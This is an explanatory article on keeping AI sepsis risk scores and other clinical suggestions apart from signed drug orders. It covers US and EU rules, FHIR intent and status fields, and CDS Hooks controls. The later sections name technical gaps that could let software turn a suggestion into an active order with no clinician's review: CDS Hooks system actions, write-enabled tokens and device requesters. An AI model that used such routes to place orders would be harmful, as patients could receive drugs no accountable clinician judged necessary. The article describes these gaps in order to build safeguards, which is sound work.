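# Keeping AI-generated clinical suggestions separate from medication orders

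## How hospital drug orders and risk scores work

A medication order is an instruction to give a patient a drug, signed by someone with the legal authority to prescribe. In a hospital, pharmacy and nursing staff act on it. Clinicians now write most orders in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main software for patient data, notes, results and orders. The same software often includes clinical decision support (CDS), which gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice when they make a decision. One form of CDS is the risk score, which usually comes from a machine-learning model and estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. Most often the condition is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. When the score is high, the software may suggest a diagnosis, a test or a drug, but the suggestion doesn't authorize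 anyone to act. Suggestions are difficult to keep separate from orders because both are now in the same software, sometimes one click apart.

### One antibiotic, from decision to dose

A hypothetical 70-year-old man on a medical ward has a fever and falling blood pressure. His physician examines him, suspects a serious infection and decides to give him piperacillin-tazobactam, an intravenous antibiotic in the penicillin family.

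In the EHR, the physician opens an order form or an order set (a prepared group of orders for one diagnosis). The form is a draft order until the physician signs it, and nobody may act on it before then. In the United States, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets the conditions under which public insurance pays hospitals, also sets the minimum content of an order. Its *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015) lists the patient's name, the date and time, the drug, its dose, frequency and route, the prescriber's name, and the patient's age and weight where the dose depends on them. The prescriber is normally the practitioner responsible for the patient's care. Others may order only where state law, hospital policy and the medical staff's rules all allow it.

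The prescriber is responsible for the choice of drug, and the software helps with part of that choice. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) reports that order entry software in US hospitals and at Helsinki University Hospital warns about duplicate drugs and about doses, including doses for older patients and those with poor kidney function. These warnings can prevent typing errors, but they do not detect that a fever has a different cause than the prescriber thinks, or that the patient once had a bad reaction to penicillin that nobody recorded.

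When prescriptions were written on paper, a clerk or pharmacist also had to read and copy them, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019). In two 1995 studies tabulated in AHRQ's *Reducing and Preventing Adverse Drug Events To Decrease Hospital Costs*, copying accounted for 11 to 12% of medication errors, compared with 39 to 49% for ordering, 26 to 38% for administration and 11 to 14% for dispensing. Electronic ordering has since removed much of the copying, but prescribing errors remain common, occurring in about 7% of prescriptions according to *Medication-related adverse events in health care*.

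The signed order goes to a pharmacist for review. CMS expects this review before the pharmacy dispenses the first dose, except in emergencies. The pharmacist checks whether the treatment is appropriate and whether it duplicates another drug, then checks the dose, frequency and route, and looks for allergies, interactions and other contraindications. Here the pharmacist might see that the man's latest kidney results mean he needs a smaller dose. The pharmacist raises any such question with the prescriber and records the outcome. The pharmacist is responsible for the review but usually works from the record without having seen the patient.

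Practice varies more than the rule suggests. Shermock and colleagues note US exceptions for urgent drugs and for drugs given with a physician present. In Helsinki, at the time of their review, pharmacists checked only certain orders, in some units, after the fact. Nurses could give a drug before anyone in the pharmacy had reviewed the order, although the hospital had begun to introduce advance checks. Autoverification, an EHR function, also passes orders that meet preset criteria without an individual pharmacist's review. *ASHP National Survey of Pharmacy Practice in Hospital Settings* (Schneider, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) found it in use at 73.4% of responding US hospitals. Only 21.6% of the 1,497 pharmacy directors surveyed replied, and the figure does not show how many orders pass this way. Judging a hospital's safeguards therefore requires knowing which orders a pharmacist sees,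 and when.

The next step is the automated dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled drug storage unit on the ward. In the same survey, 86.1% of hospitals used cabinets as the main way of distributing maintenance doses. A "profiled" cabinet is linked to each patient's verified orders, so a nurse cannot take out a routine drug until the pharmacist has approved it. The pharmacy is responsible for the drugs in the drawers, and the nurse is responsible for what they take out. A nurse can still pick the wrong item, and someone may have restocked a drawer with the wrong drug.

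Cabinets also have an override for urgent cases. *Medication Overrides Pose Much Higher Level of Risk* describes how emergency departments give certain drugs override status, so that staff can remove them for any patient without a written order or a pharmacist's review. This is sometimes necessary, but it removes a check. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Problems Associated with Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2005) describes a patient who received one dose of the same antibiotic, piperacillin-tazobactam, in the emergency department and another on a ward. Staff had taken both doses from a cabinet before the pharmacist's review. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, recommends profiled cabinets and monitoring of overrides in its *Guidelines for the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Cabinets*.

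At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the barcode on the drug, and the EHR warns if either doesn't match the order. The nurse is responsible for the "five rights": right patient, drug, dose, route and time. Administration is the last chance to stop an error. *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration* cites research in which 34% of drug-related harm in hospital arose at this stage and staff intercepted less than 2% of it in time. It also cites a 41% fall in administration errors, excluding timing errors, where hospitals introduced scanning. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* reports a smaller change at a Dutch university hospital, where observers found errors in 19.5% of administrations before the hospital introduced scanning and single-dose packaging, and in 15.8% afterwards. The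 study had no control group, so other changes on the wards may account for some of the difference.

Scanning compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the order, so if the order is wrong, the scan will confirm the wrong drug. Shermock and colleagues call the pharmacist's verification a crucial defence for this reason.

### How a risk score becomes an alert

Computer advice on antibiotics is older than the EHR. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, trace it to MYCIN, a 1970s program that applied hand-written IF–THEN rules to severe infections. Most current risk scores come from supervised learning instead. Developers collect past patient records with known outcomes and label each one, for example as sepsis or no sepsis. They then fit a model that links measurements such as heart rate and laboratory results to the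 label, and use it to estimate risk for new patients. These estimates will be less accurate if the past records include few patients from some group or if clinicians labelled the cases inconsistently.

Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, report that the developers of Sepsis Watch, at Duke University in North Carolina, used 86 variables from 50,000 patient records. The live system recalculates each patient's score every five minutes from whatever is then in the EHR, so the score doesn't reflect a blood pressure that a nurse has measured but not yet entered.

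A risk score triggers no action until the hospital sets a threshold and decides what should happen above it. The software may show an interruptive alert, a message that stops the clinician's work until it is answered. It may instead colour a field on a dashboard, add the patient to a worklist or page a response team. Duke chose a dashboard that rapid-response nurses watch. A score comes closest to a prescription when the alert is linked to an order set, as it is in some hospitals. In one design that Amusa and colleagues describe, the clinician ticks a box in the sepsis alert to open the orders. Published studies often leave out the threshold, the refresh interval and the screen design, which makes a successful set-up hard for other hospitals to copy.

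### Reading the accuracy figures

Discussions of these scores regularly use four measures. The following table uses invented data for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and a score with one fixed threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the score flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the score does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (40 of 135, or about 30%). Even with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the score produces more than two false alarms for every true one, because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it.

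PPV also depends on how common sepsis is on the ward. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the score flags 8 of them along with 99 patients who don't have it. The PPV then drops to about 7%. A vendor's PPV from an intensive care unit is therefore a poor guide to the PPV on a general ward.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the original group of 1,000, a lower threshold might catch 45 of the 50 septic patients but increase false alarms from 95 to 190. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, while specificity would fall to 80% and PPV to 19%. The better threshold depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many false alarms the staff can work through, which these statistics don't measure.

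The fourth measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 50 septic and 950 other patients form 47,500 pairs, and with an AUROC of 0.9 the septic patient would have the higher score in 42,750 of them. AUROC is useful for comparing models on the same patients, but it does not show how many alerts a nurse should expect or how many will be real, which is what a hospital most needs to know before buying a score.

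### Why sepsis became the test case

The current definition of sepsis dates from 2016. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* give it as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". The 1992 definition required only an infection plus signs of general inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse. It caught most cases but was poor at identifying the patients whose organs would fail. As *Sepsis*, a 2019 review, points out, those signs are part of the normal response to a pneumonia or a urinary tract infection. The change also affects software, because developers need a definition to label training records, and two models that predict "sepsis" may flag different patients if their developers used different definitions.

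*Platelets in Sepsis* puts hospital mortality from sepsis above 10%, and above 40% once a patient is in septic shock, the most severe form. Sepsis is hard to detect early. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* lists the early signs: fast pulse and breathing, low blood pressure, confusion, fever, low urine output and raised lactate in the blood. Any of these can have another cause in a very sick patient, so no single sign is enough to diagnose sepsis.

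Sepsis attracts developers because it is common and often fatal, early treatment helps, and much of the relevant data is already in the EHR. Hadweh and colleagues cite models reported to detect sepsis 4 to 12 hours before clinicians recognised it. Sepsis accounts for most of the live deployments that Amusa and colleagues found, largely in big academic hospitals in rich countries. But a model works from the same ambiguous signs as the physician. Although it can combine more of them, and more often, they are still not specific to sepsis. Independent testing of one widely used model found a PPV of only 12%.

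### What an order contains that a score does not

A risk score estimates a probability. Most of what goes into a drug order, which commits the hospital to giving a particular drug to a particular person, is not part of that estimate.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that two patients each have a 40% risk of sepsis. One has failing kidneys and has had a life-threatening allergic reaction (anaphylaxis) to penicillin. The other is dying of cancer and has asked for comfort care only. Neither should receive the standard antibiotic order. A patient may also have another diagnosis, such as internal bleeding that is causing low blood pressure, and need other treatment first. Even for a patient with none of these complications, a model that estimates the probability of sepsis has not estimated the probability that a particular drug, at a particular dose, will do more good than harm.

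An order also has the prescriber's name on it, so a pharmacist who doubts the dose knows whom to call, and colleagues can ask afterwards why the prescriber chose that drug. The people who developed a risk score, and those who chose to install it at the hospital, have not examined the patient.

After an order is signed, the pharmacist reviews it against the record, the cabinet releases the drug it names, and the barcode scan confirms that the drug matches the order. A pharmacist may question an antibiotic that seems out of place, but none of these steps repeats the bedside examination. If software could turn a high score into a signed order, the patient could receive the drug without anyone noticing that no one had judged whether it was needed. The safeguard therefore has to come before the signature. This safeguard is concurrence, a named clinician's recorded decision to accept a suggestion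 after reviewing the patient. Recording a click is easier than ensuring that the clinician actually reviewed the patient, especially since people tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong (automation bias).

In a hospital that uses such scores, a person must make the decision, and make it quickly, because a patient with septic shock cannot wait for a committee or a long form. Care must also continue when the network or software fails. These requirements conflict. A second reviewer may catch a mistake but delay the first dose. A one-click order set saves time but makes it easier to sign without thinking. Paper forms keep treatment going during an outage, but they bring back handwriting and lack dose warnings and barcode matching.

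## Deciding what a risk score may start without a physician

Getting a physician's concurrence takes time, and much of what a risk score can start does not need it. A score can appear on a screen without anyone's approval, but an antibiotic needs concurrence because staff cannot take it back once it is in the patient's vein. The table below lists seven things a score could start, roughly in order of how close each one comes to giving a dose. The last column describes US hospitals.

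| What the score starts | Cost of a false alarm | Can staff undo it? | Who must authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a number | A glance, and perhaps needless worry | Yes | The hospital, when it installs the score |
| Notifies someone | An interruption, and less attention to later alerts | Staff can dismiss the alert but not recover the time | The hospital, which sets the threshold and chooses the recipient |
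| Summons a team | Several people leave other patients | The team can leave again, but the time is lost | The hospital, through its emergency response policy |
| Starts a test under a standing order | A needle, laboratory work, and sometimes a misleading result that leads to more tests | No, but the harm is usually small | Medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders in advance; a practitioner signs afterwards |
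| Prepares a draft order | Time to read and delete it, and the risk that someone signs too readily | Yes, until someone signs it | The hospital approves the template; nobody may act on the draft |
| Places an order | Work for pharmacy and nursing, and possibly an unnecessary dose | Only if someone cancels it in time | A practitioner who may legally prescribe and is responsible for the patient |
| Gives a drug | Side effects, allergic reactions, treatment for the wrong illness | No | The same practitioner, through a signed order or a valid standing order |

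The consequences of a false alarm quickly become more serious towards the bottom of the table. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the score flagged 135, of whom 95 did not have sepsis. If the score only colours a field on a dashboard, nurses check 95 fields unnecessarily. If it summons a rapid-response team and each visit takes 15 minutes (also an invented figure), the team spends almost 24 hours with those 95 patients. If it starts an antibiotic, 95 people without sepsis receive an intravenous drug. Some of them may have a milder infection that needed treatment anyway. The others risk an allergic reaction, kidney damage or a later gut infection without any benefit.

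The draft order comes later in the table than the blood test because a busy clinician can turn a draft into an order with one click, whereas someone still has to decide on the treatment after a blood result. This placement is open to argument, since a blood test involves a needle and the draft might therefore seem milder.

For suspected sepsis, a draft order is a sensible limit on what a risk score may start without a physician. A hospital can let the score start anything up to that point if the right people have approved the arrangement in advance, but anything further needs a physician's agreement. Two areas of US law affect this limit and are easy to confuse. Hospital regulations determine who may order a drug, while device law determines which software the government regulates.

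### Who may order a drug in a US hospital

The *Condition of participation* on nursing services, 42 CFR 482.23, sets the federal minimum. Staff must give drugs in accordance with federal and state law, accepted standards of practice and the orders of the practitioners responsible for the patient's care. With few exceptions, a practitioner must document and sign each order. The practitioner must be responsible for the patient and authorised to write orders under both state law and hospital policy. Hospitals may use spoken orders only infrequently, and only authorised staff may accept them.

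The practitioner need not be a physician. A CMS rule (Federal Register, 2012) opened ordering to other practitioners, but state law and each hospital's own rules must also permit it, so a nurse practitioner may be able to sign an order for piperacillin-tazobactam in one hospital and not in another. The regulation does not provide for software to sign orders. A model has no licence or scope of practice, and it cannot be responsible for a patient's care.

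Influenza and pneumococcal vaccines are an exception. Nurses may give them under a physician-approved hospital policy, without a signed order for each patient, but someone must first check for contraindications.

Standing orders give hospitals more room. A standing order is a protocol approved in advance that lets staff start defined steps when defined conditions are met, so a nurse can begin before a practitioner has written anything for that particular patient. The Code of Federal Regulations allows this in 42 CFR 482.24, the section on medical records, if the hospital meets four conditions:

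- The medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders have reviewed and approved the protocol.
- The protocol is consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines.
- The same groups review it regularly to determine whether it is still useful and safe.
- The ordering practitioner, or another who is responsible for the patient and has the authority, promptly dates, times and authenticates the order in the patient's record.

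These conditions date from the 2012 rule and appear in the same words in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). They are older than most of the machine-learning scores that hospitals now want to connect to them.

Hospitals use terms such as "order set" and "protocol" loosely, so the name does not determine whether the four conditions apply. An order set that only gives a physician a menu for building an order is not a standing order for this purpose. If a nurse can start part of an order set alone, such as a potassium replacement protocol, that part has to meet all four conditions.

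The protocol must also state when a nurse may start it, precisely enough that the nurse does not have to make a decision beyond their licence. The treatment must still be appropriate for the individual patient. A practitioner who later finds that it was unnecessary can cancel the order or refuse to authenticate it, and the record must show that they did. This later review is a reasonable safeguard for a blood test, but with a drug it can only prevent doses after the first.

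The federal text does not forbid a hospital from using a risk score as a protocol's starting condition. A threshold is precise, and a nurse can read it without special judgement. But the hospital would have to show that the protocol agrees with national guidelines. A guideline that supports a lactate test when a clinician suspects sepsis does not automatically support one for every patient whom a particular vendor's model flags.

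Tests are the easiest actions to justify starting without a physician. The American Medical Association (2026) says federal rules do not prohibit standing orders for common tests, such as urinalysis and electrocardiograms. In a letter on standing orders, CMS wrote that the responsible practitioner must authenticate the order, but that the timing of this documentation should not obstruct an effective response to an emergency.

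42 CFR 482.23 also lets staff give drugs under standing orders that meet the four conditions. Federal hospital rules alone therefore do not prevent a hospital from writing a protocol in which a nurse gives an antibiotic after a high score, though state law might. The hospital would also have to defend the protocol on the evidence, which would be hard with a score that is wrong about most of the patients it flags.

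### Which software the FDA regulates

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and the legal definition of a device includes some software. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed certain decision support software from that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version published earlier that month, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance is not binding, and the underlying criteria in the law have not changed. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four:

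1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from equipment that takes measurements from the body. A pattern means repeated or sequential measurements. Routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not count as one, but hourly pulse oximetry and heart rate readings do, even if the software takes them from the EHR.
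2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement. A list of treatment options meets this criterion. A specific diagnosis or treatment instruction does not.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the input data, and how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show when data are missing or unexpected.

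Taken alone, the third criterion would make software a device if it names only the one suitable drug, but possibly not if it also lists two poor alternatives. The January guidance addresses this awkward result. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements.

One of its examples is software that recommends a specific FDA-approved antibiotic for a professional to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the same software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose a bacterial infection, the agency would still regulate it. Under this leniency, a product that names a drug may reach the ward without any FDA review of how good its recommendations are, so the hospital has to check them itself.

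Urgent uses generally stay regulated because of the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. Its device example 11 is software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. This software is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision.

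Example 29 concerns digoxin, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. The software uses symptoms, earlier diagnoses and the level of digoxin in the blood to estimate the likelihood of poisoning, and it indicates an antidote for patients at high risk. The FDA regulates it for the same reasons it regulates the sepsis alarm. Software that flags low potassium or magnesium when someone prescribes digoxin can fall outside the definition of a device. It gives the prescriber a fact to consider, whereas the antidote software points to a specific, urgent treatment.

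The next table compares several of the agency's examples.

| What the software does | Position under the guidance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists test and treatment orders for adults with pneumonia symptoms | Not a device, if the professional can review the basis | Offers options |
| Names one antibiotic to consider | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules, if the software meets the other criteria | Only one option is appropriate |
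| Predicts future cardiovascular events from routine data | Same as for the antibiotic | A single estimate is appropriate |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Regulated | Too little time to review the basis |
| Alerts staff to possible sepsis | Regulated | Specific diagnosis, urgent decision |
| Indicates the digoxin antidote | Regulated | Specific treatment, urgent decision |

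The boundary is less sharp than it appears in the table. An official said in a March town hall on the guidance, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that a single risk score can qualify for enforcement discretion. Use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and an alert can fall outside the device definition if the professional has enough time to consider its basis. A prediction of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail the fourth criterion.

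A vendor might therefore argue that a list of patients at risk of sepsis, which a team reviews on its morning round, is not the same product as an alarm. The antibiotic example also depends on context. A recommendation for a stable patient with a urinary tract infection may escape enforcement, but the argument for leniency is much weaker if the same recommendation is for a patient whose blood pressure is falling, because the decision is urgent.

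The guidance covers which products are regulated devices, not who may prescribe. For its purposes, the FDA counts registered nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers as health care professionals, although many of them cannot sign an order for an antibiotic. Neither a software recommendation nor FDA clearance of a sepsis alarm gives the professional or the alarm authority to order treatment. A hospital therefore needs to establish the product's regulatory status for the exact use it plans, and separately decide who will sign the orders that follow.

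### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers more decision support software than US device law does, and has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, and the class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the product before the manufacturer can sell it.

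The EU's AI Act adds duties for software that uses AI. An AI system is "high-risk" under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Most commercial sepsis scores would qualify. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

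Article 14 requires stronger oversight as a system's risk and autonomy increase, so a score that placed its own drug orders would need much tighter control than one that colours a field on a dashboard. The ability to reverse an output is also of little use once the patient has received the dose. The article does not require a physician to approve every output, and it leaves the question of who may prescribe to national law.

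These duties will not apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2027. For a separate list of high-risk uses, they apply from 2 December 2027. That list includes systems for triage of emergency patients, so a hospital that wants to rank emergency patients by score should ask the vendor which date applies. The Medical Device Regulation and national prescribing laws already apply.

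### Insulin pumps and prescription renewals

Automated insulin delivery systems already work without a clinician approving each dose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm predicts future levels, and a pump increases, reduces or stops the flow of insulin. Users of most systems still have to enter meals.

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) compared one such system with a sensor and pump that lacked this automation, in 168 people. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%.

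Insulin can kill, but automated insulin delivery differs from giving antibiotics for suspected sepsis mainly in its feedback. The sensor measures glucose, which the insulin changes, and the pump gives small amounts that the algorithm can reduce or stop as new readings arrive. The diagnosis is also settled, and a clinician has prescribed the system and chosen settings for that patient.

A sepsis score has no equivalent measurement to show ten minutes later whether the antibiotic was the right one. Blood cultures usually take a day or more, and a patient with a severe penicillin allergy can react to the first dose.

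The FDA also regulates automated insulin software. It considers even a program that only calculates a patient's mealtime dose to be a device, because the program's recommendations go to someone who is not a health care professional and support a time-critical decision.

Utah's programme for prescription renewals is a harder test, because the software makes a decision that a prescriber would otherwise make. In January 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system questions patients and renews their existing prescriptions. At launch the programme covered about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excluded pain medication and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could renew drugs in that class on its own, and the system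 was to refer uncertain cases to a physician. The programme is a pilot that depends on temporary relief from some state rules, so anyone citing it as a precedent should first check whether the agreement is still in force, and on what terms.

Before a prescription renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The patient has already taken it, so an immediate allergic reaction would probably have appeared, and a doubtful case can usually wait a day for a physician. None of this is true of a first antibiotic dose for suspected sepsis. Renewals can still go wrong, for example if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated or another doctor has added a drug that interacts with the old one.

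Utah shows that a state can change its rules on who, or what, may authorise a prescription. That change alone would not let software order drugs in a hospital, because the federal rule also requires authority under hospital policy and a practitioner who is responsible for the patient's care.

### The case for more automation

Requiring a physician's signature delays treatment for patients who do have sepsis, especially at night, when one physician may be covering several wards. Standing orders already let nurses begin some treatments when a patient meets set criteria, and software could apply those criteria more consistently. Most of the US hospitals in the survey by Schneider and colleagues already let software pass some orders without an individual pharmacist's review. A signature also adds no judgement if physicians sign whatever appears on the screen.

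A simple calculation helps to weigh this argument. Suppose that software gave the first antibiotic dose to every flagged patient, and compare this with a clinician who would later treat only those with sepsis. Let *p* be the PPV, *B* the average benefit to a patient with sepsis of getting the dose earlier, and *H* the average harm of an unnecessary dose to a patient without it. Automatic treatment does more good than harm when

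*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *B*/*H* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The benefit has to be more than 2.4 times the harm with the invented score's PPV of about 30%, and more than 7.3 times the harm with a PPV of 12%, as in the independent test of a widely used model. *B* includes only the part of the antibiotics' benefit that comes from not waiting for the clinician. That part may be very small if the clinician can be at the bedside in ten minutes, but it may be large if nobody can come for three hours.

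The calculation understates the case for automation because it assumes a clinician who never makes a mistake. Real clinicians miss some cases of sepsis and give antibiotics to some patients who don't need them. But the calculation also omits some of automation's harms, because it leaves out patients who have sepsis but are allergic to the chosen drug, and the contribution of unnecessary antibiotics to resistance.

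A hospital could therefore make a reasonable case for going further where clinicians are far away, the score has a high PPV among the patients concerned, and someone has already checked their allergies. It would need a controlled trial to show the benefit is real. Most hospitals can save some of the same time with less risk by having the software start the blood tests under a standing order and fill in the draft order while the clinician is on the way to the bedside. The order is then ready to sign if the examination supports it.

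## Building the separation into the ordering software

A hospital policy can restrict antibiotic orders to authorised clinicians, but software can enforce this only if it stores suggestions and orders differently. Many hospitals exchange such data in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format from Health Level Seven International (HL7). FHIR has a separate record type for each kind of information, such as a patient or a laboratory result. HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* describes the type used for drug orders, which also holds proposals. A suggestion of piperacillin-tazobactam can therefore look almost identical to a signed order for it, with the same patient, drug and dose. Two short fields, "intent" and "status", distinguish them.

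### Intent and status

The intent field records how much authority a request carries. In HL7's *Medication request intent*, a "proposal" is a suggestion, from a person or software, that doesn't authorise anyone to act. A "plan" records an intention to make something happen, also without authorising others to act. An "order" authorises action. A "reflex-order" also authorises action, but software generates it automatically from an earlier authorisation and the first results of carrying it out. In laboratories, for example, an abnormal thyroid result can trigger a second test on the same blood sample.

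The status field records whether staff may act on the request now. HL7's *Medicationrequest status* defines "draft" as not yet actionable, for example because the request still needs sign-off, and "active" as actionable. Software has to read both the status and intent fields, because a proposal can be active, which only means that the suggestion is current, and an order can still be a draft.

Under HL7's *Detailed Descriptions for the elements in the MedicationRequest resource*, part of the draft for the next FHIR release, a record's intent should not change. When a clinician agrees with a proposal, the software creates a new record with the intent "order" and a "basedOn" link to the proposal. Software updates the status in the existing record, so changing one word turns a draft order into an active one.

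HL7 also expects devices to create only proposals and plans, and only practitioners to create original orders. This expectation is a comment in the documentation, and the format does not enforce it. The "requester" field accepts a device whatever the intent, so an order that names a sepsis model as its requester can be valid FHIR. The hospital has to add its own check to reject such orders.

Release 5 is the current version of FHIR, and HL7 members are voting on Release 6, but many hospital connections still use Release 4. The codes above mean the same in Release 4 as in two Release 6 drafts from November, HL7's *MedicationRequest Intent Codes* (2026) and *MedicationRequest Status Codes* (2026). The draft status list also includes "ended", which Release 4 lacks, so a pharmacy system should refuse any code it does not recognise instead of treating it as active.

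### What the pharmacy should refuse

The rules in this table follow from HL7's definitions, although HL7 does not publish them in this form. A "filler-order" is the pharmacy's own version of an order it has received, and an "instance-order" covers a single dose on the nurse's schedule.

| Intent | Status | What the pharmacy system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, plan or option | Any, including active | Refuse it |
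| Order or original-order | Draft | Refuse it |
| Order or original-order | Active | Confirm the signer, then pass it to a pharmacist |
| Reflex-order | Active | Refuse it unless it links to a signed order or valid standing order that covers this drug |
| Filler-order or instance-order | Active | Accept it only with a link to a signed order |
| Any | On hold, stopped, cancelled, ended, completed, entered in error or unknown | Release nothing |

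Reflex orders are the easiest to miss. HL7's *MedicationRequest Intent Codes* (2025) places the code for them beneath "order", so a filter that accepts "order" and everything under it will also accept these automatic orders. A vendor could use the code for an antibiotic that follows a high lactate result, which may be legitimate if a standing order covers the drug. But a risk score does not result from carrying out an earlier order, so a high score alone should never produce a reflex order.

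The pharmacy system also has to check the "doNotPerform" field. When its value is true, the record is an instruction not to give the drug, and software that ignores the field would treat the record as an order to give it.

Standard validation software can enforce part of this separation. A prescription profile from HL7 Europe requires the intent to be "order", so a validator rejects proposals. The profile does not fix the status in the same way, so a draft could pass. A rule in HL7's *Da Vinci* guide for insurance coverage requires a requester on every kind of order, including reflex orders. The rule checks that the field has an entry, but not whether the requester may prescribe.

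### How outside advice reaches the EHR

Some sepsis models run inside the EHR and others on a vendor's servers. HL7's *CDS Hooks* is the standard outside software uses to return advice to the EHR. A hook is a point in the clinician's work, such as opening a patient's chart. When the clinician reaches it, the EHR sends the outside service a request with the patient's and user's identifiers. The service should answer within about half a second, and the EHR displays the answer as one or more cards.

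In CDS Hooks, the EHR starts every exchange, so CDS Hooks cannot send an alert if a score crosses its threshold while nobody has the chart open. For those cases, the hospital needs a page or another alert to bring a clinician to the patient.

A card has a summary of under 140 characters, a level of urgency and a source. It may also have suggestions, which the EHR can show as buttons. Each suggestion contains one or more actions that create, change or delete a record, and a user who accepts the suggestion accepts all of them. If a vendor puts blood cultures, a lactate test and an antibiotic into one suggestion, the physician cannot accept the tests without the antibiotic, so the antibiotic should be a separate suggestion with its own button.

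The service can also return "systemActions", which have the same format as the actions in a suggestion but do not appear on a card. HL7 allows the EHR to apply them without asking the user, and the general format does not exclude drug orders. Software could therefore use a system action to create an active antibiotic order if the EHR's settings allowed it.

System actions have harmless uses. Health Samurai, a health software company, uses them to add insurance coverage details to draft orders, and an HL7 proposal describes the same use. But an "update" action replaces the whole record, including the dose. If one arrives just before a physician signs, the physician could sign a dose they have not read. A hospital should block system actions on drug records by default, allow named exceptions such as coverage details, and have the EHR compare every other field before and after each allowed action.

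The standard's wording has caused confusion here. A change request to HL7, still unresolved in 2024, would have the standard state that system actions and suggestions are not interchangeable, and that anything needing a user's review must be a suggestion. A hospital can put the same wording into its contract with the vendor.

A vendor that claims to support "CDS Hooks" should say which version it supports and whether its product ever sends system actions. HL7's *Change Log* shows that version 2.0.0 added system actions and feedback to the service, and that version 2.0.1 made no substantive changes. HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026), a build report of 24 November, shows version 3.0.0 in preparation and the 2.0 series still current.

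### Controls from the model's account to the dose

**The model should be able to read records but not sign orders.** With CDS Hooks, the EHR can give the service a temporary access token that lists which data the service may use. In HL7's example, the token is read-only and lasts 300 seconds. Because the token is tied to the current user's session, one with write permission could let the service create records under the physician's authority. The hospital should issue read-only tokens and revoke each one when the exchange ends. A model that runs inside the EHR needs its own account with the same limits.

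**Signing needs a fresh login.** To sign, the clinician enters a password, or taps a badge and enters a PIN. The EHR then confirms that this person may prescribe the drug for this patient. An open session is not enough, because a colleague could be using the same computer. HL7's *order-sign* describes a hook that fires when the clinician is ready to sign, while the order is still a draft. Checks at this point should finish before the login, so that nothing in the order can change afterwards. Repeated logins take time in an emergency, which is a reason to prefer a badge to a long password.

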